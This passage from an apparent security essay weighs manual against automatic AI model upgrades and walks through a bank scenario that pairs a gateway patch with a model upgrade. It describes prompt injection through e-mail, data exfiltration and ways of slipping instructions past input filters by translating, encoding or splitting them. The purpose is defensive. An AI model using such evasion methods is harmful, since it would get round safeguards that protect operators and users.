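Nagvekar suggests upgrading high-risk or regulated systems manually, important ones when their current model is retired, and the rest whenever a new default is released. This protects the most important systems from untested changes, but it may leave them with the oldest weaknesses. The choice should also depend on how exposed a system is to attack. An important assistant that reads e-mail from strangers needs manual approval with a short deadline, while one that only summarises the company's own manuals can wait.

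### Objections to automatic upgrading

An automatic upgrade is worse than a manual one mainly for customers who would have tested the new version in time. Opponents of automatic upgrades point out that a new model can break an application overnight, and Xu and Wu's results support this. But a customer who never tests will face the same problem when the old model is retired, probably after a larger change.

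A harder objection to answer is that the new version may be less secure than the old one, as Gemma 3 and Claude Fable 5.1 were in jailbreak tests. A customer who upgrades automatically is assuming that the developer's new versions are usually more secure, which seems a safer assumption for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

Automatic updates can also spread one fault to every user at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Vendors can prevent most of that damage by releasing updates in stages. Malicious releases are a larger danger for downloaded software than for hosted models. Users can avoid many of them by waiting a short time before installing new releases, with an exception for genuine security fixes.

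The EU accepts some of the arguments against automatic updates. According to its explanation of the Cyber Resilience Act, the automatic-update requirement does not cover products for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. Manufacturers must still tell customers who use these products about vulnerabilities and provide fixes without delay. Automatic replacement is unsuitable where a regulator must approve a particular model, although manufacturers can use a change control plan to prepare some changes in advance.

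### Protection before the upgrade

Compensating controls matter most when attackers move faster than any customer could install a fix. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Symantec analyst Dick O'Brien gives the example of PHP2Shell, a set of flaws published in October 2026. The first reported attempt to exploit them after publication came 19 minutes later, and Amazon had detected one four days before publication. O'Brien advises companies to measure how quickly they mitigate a danger rather than how quickly they patch it. This advice is sound for the first hours, but Symantec sells products for this purpose, and companies can use a control as an excuse for leaving the flaw unfixed.

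Network restrictions are usually the quickest control. A company can block internet connections to a vulnerable server, or allow connections only from the machines that need it. This does little against prompt injection, because the attack arrives in an ordinary e-mail or web page. Restricting outgoing connections can help, because an attack like EchoLeak has to send the stolen data somewhere. The company can limit an assistant to a short list of approved addresses, though attackers may still find a way to send data through one of them.

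Reducing an agent's permissions limits the damage from an attack, though it doesn't stop the attack from succeeding. Upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced successful attacks in Gray Swan's test by 64%. A customer who kept the old model but removed the permissions responsible for 64% of the damage from a typical attack would reduce the expected loss by the same amount. O'Brien recommends giving every agent and access token only the permissions it needs, and tying each action to a named person. But someone then has to do the agent's work by hand, so companies come under pressure to restore the permissions early.

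After a suspected break-in, the company also has to replace its credentials. It should isolate and repair the affected server first, because an attacker who still controls it can steal the new keys too. It should then issue new keys, cancel the old ones and search the records for any use of them. When there is clear evidence of theft, it should cancel the old keys at once, even if that interrupts the service.

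Filters on a model's inputs and outputs can work well against known attacks, but they don't change the model itself. An attacker needs only one wording that gets past the filter and still works on the model, and can look for it by translating the instruction, encoding it or splitting it across several documents. Even with Anthropic's additional safeguards, an attacker who made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a better than even chance of getting through.

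A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages. If 100 of a million messages are attacks, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other messages would stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate messages. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Staff who get that many false alarms will usually relax the filter.

### Two fixes at a bank on the same day

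Suppose a bank uses an assistant that reads customers' e-mails, drafts replies and can change a customer's address. The assistant calls a pinned version of a hosted model through a gateway that the bank runs. The gateway is open to the internet because a partner company uses it.

One morning the bank receives two alerts. The first is about a flaw in the gateway that lets outsiders take complete control of it. Attackers are already exploiting the flaw with automated tools, and a patch is available. The second is about a new version of the model from its developer, which follows hidden instructions in 2% of test attacks, compared with 6% for the version the bank uses.

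The bank follows CISA's directive voluntarily. The gateway flaw meets all four criteria for the strictest deadline, which CyberScoop gives as three days plus a check for earlier break-ins. The model upgrade has no such deadline.

| Day | Gateway | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block outside access, save evidence, find out which release contains the fix | Stop the assistant changing addresses, have staff approve every reply, start the comparison |
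| 1 | Patch a test copy, try the known attack on it, move 10% of traffic to a patched copy | Review the answers that changed |
| 2 | Move the remaining traffic, replace keys and passwords | Correct the prompts |
| 3 | Confirm that old keys no longer work, restore the partner's access, close the alert | Repeat the tests |
| 4–9 | | Test hidden instructions and have independent staff validate the model |
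| 10–12 | | Move 5%, then 25%, then 50% of customers |
| 13 | | Move everyone and consider restoring the permission |
| 43 | | Delete the old deployment and close the alert |

The bank can patch the gateway within three days because the fix changes only a few lines of code and shouldn't alter the model's answers. Its installation tool normally waits a week before accepting a new release, but skips the wait for fixes listed in an independent database. If the patched gateway fails, the bank can return to the old version only while outside access is blocked. If the fix had been available only as part of a large new release, as with Langflow, testing might have taken longer than three days, and the network block would have had to stay in place.

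The new model needs more time because it may answer any customer differently. The old one handles all traffic for ten days and part of it for another three, for an average exposure of 12.2 days. If 20 attack e-mails arrive each day, the delay allows about ten more successful attacks than an immediate upgrade would (12.2 × 20 × 4%). None of these attacks can change an address. Employees review replies before they go out but will probably miss some manipulated ones, so the bank still has a reason to finish the upgrade on time.

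The bank keeps the old deployment for 30 days after the move so it can switch back if needed and find any program that still calls it. On day 31 of the process, a monthly reporting job that was missing from the inventory calls the old deployment. The job's owner has 12 days to move the job before the bank deletes that deployment.
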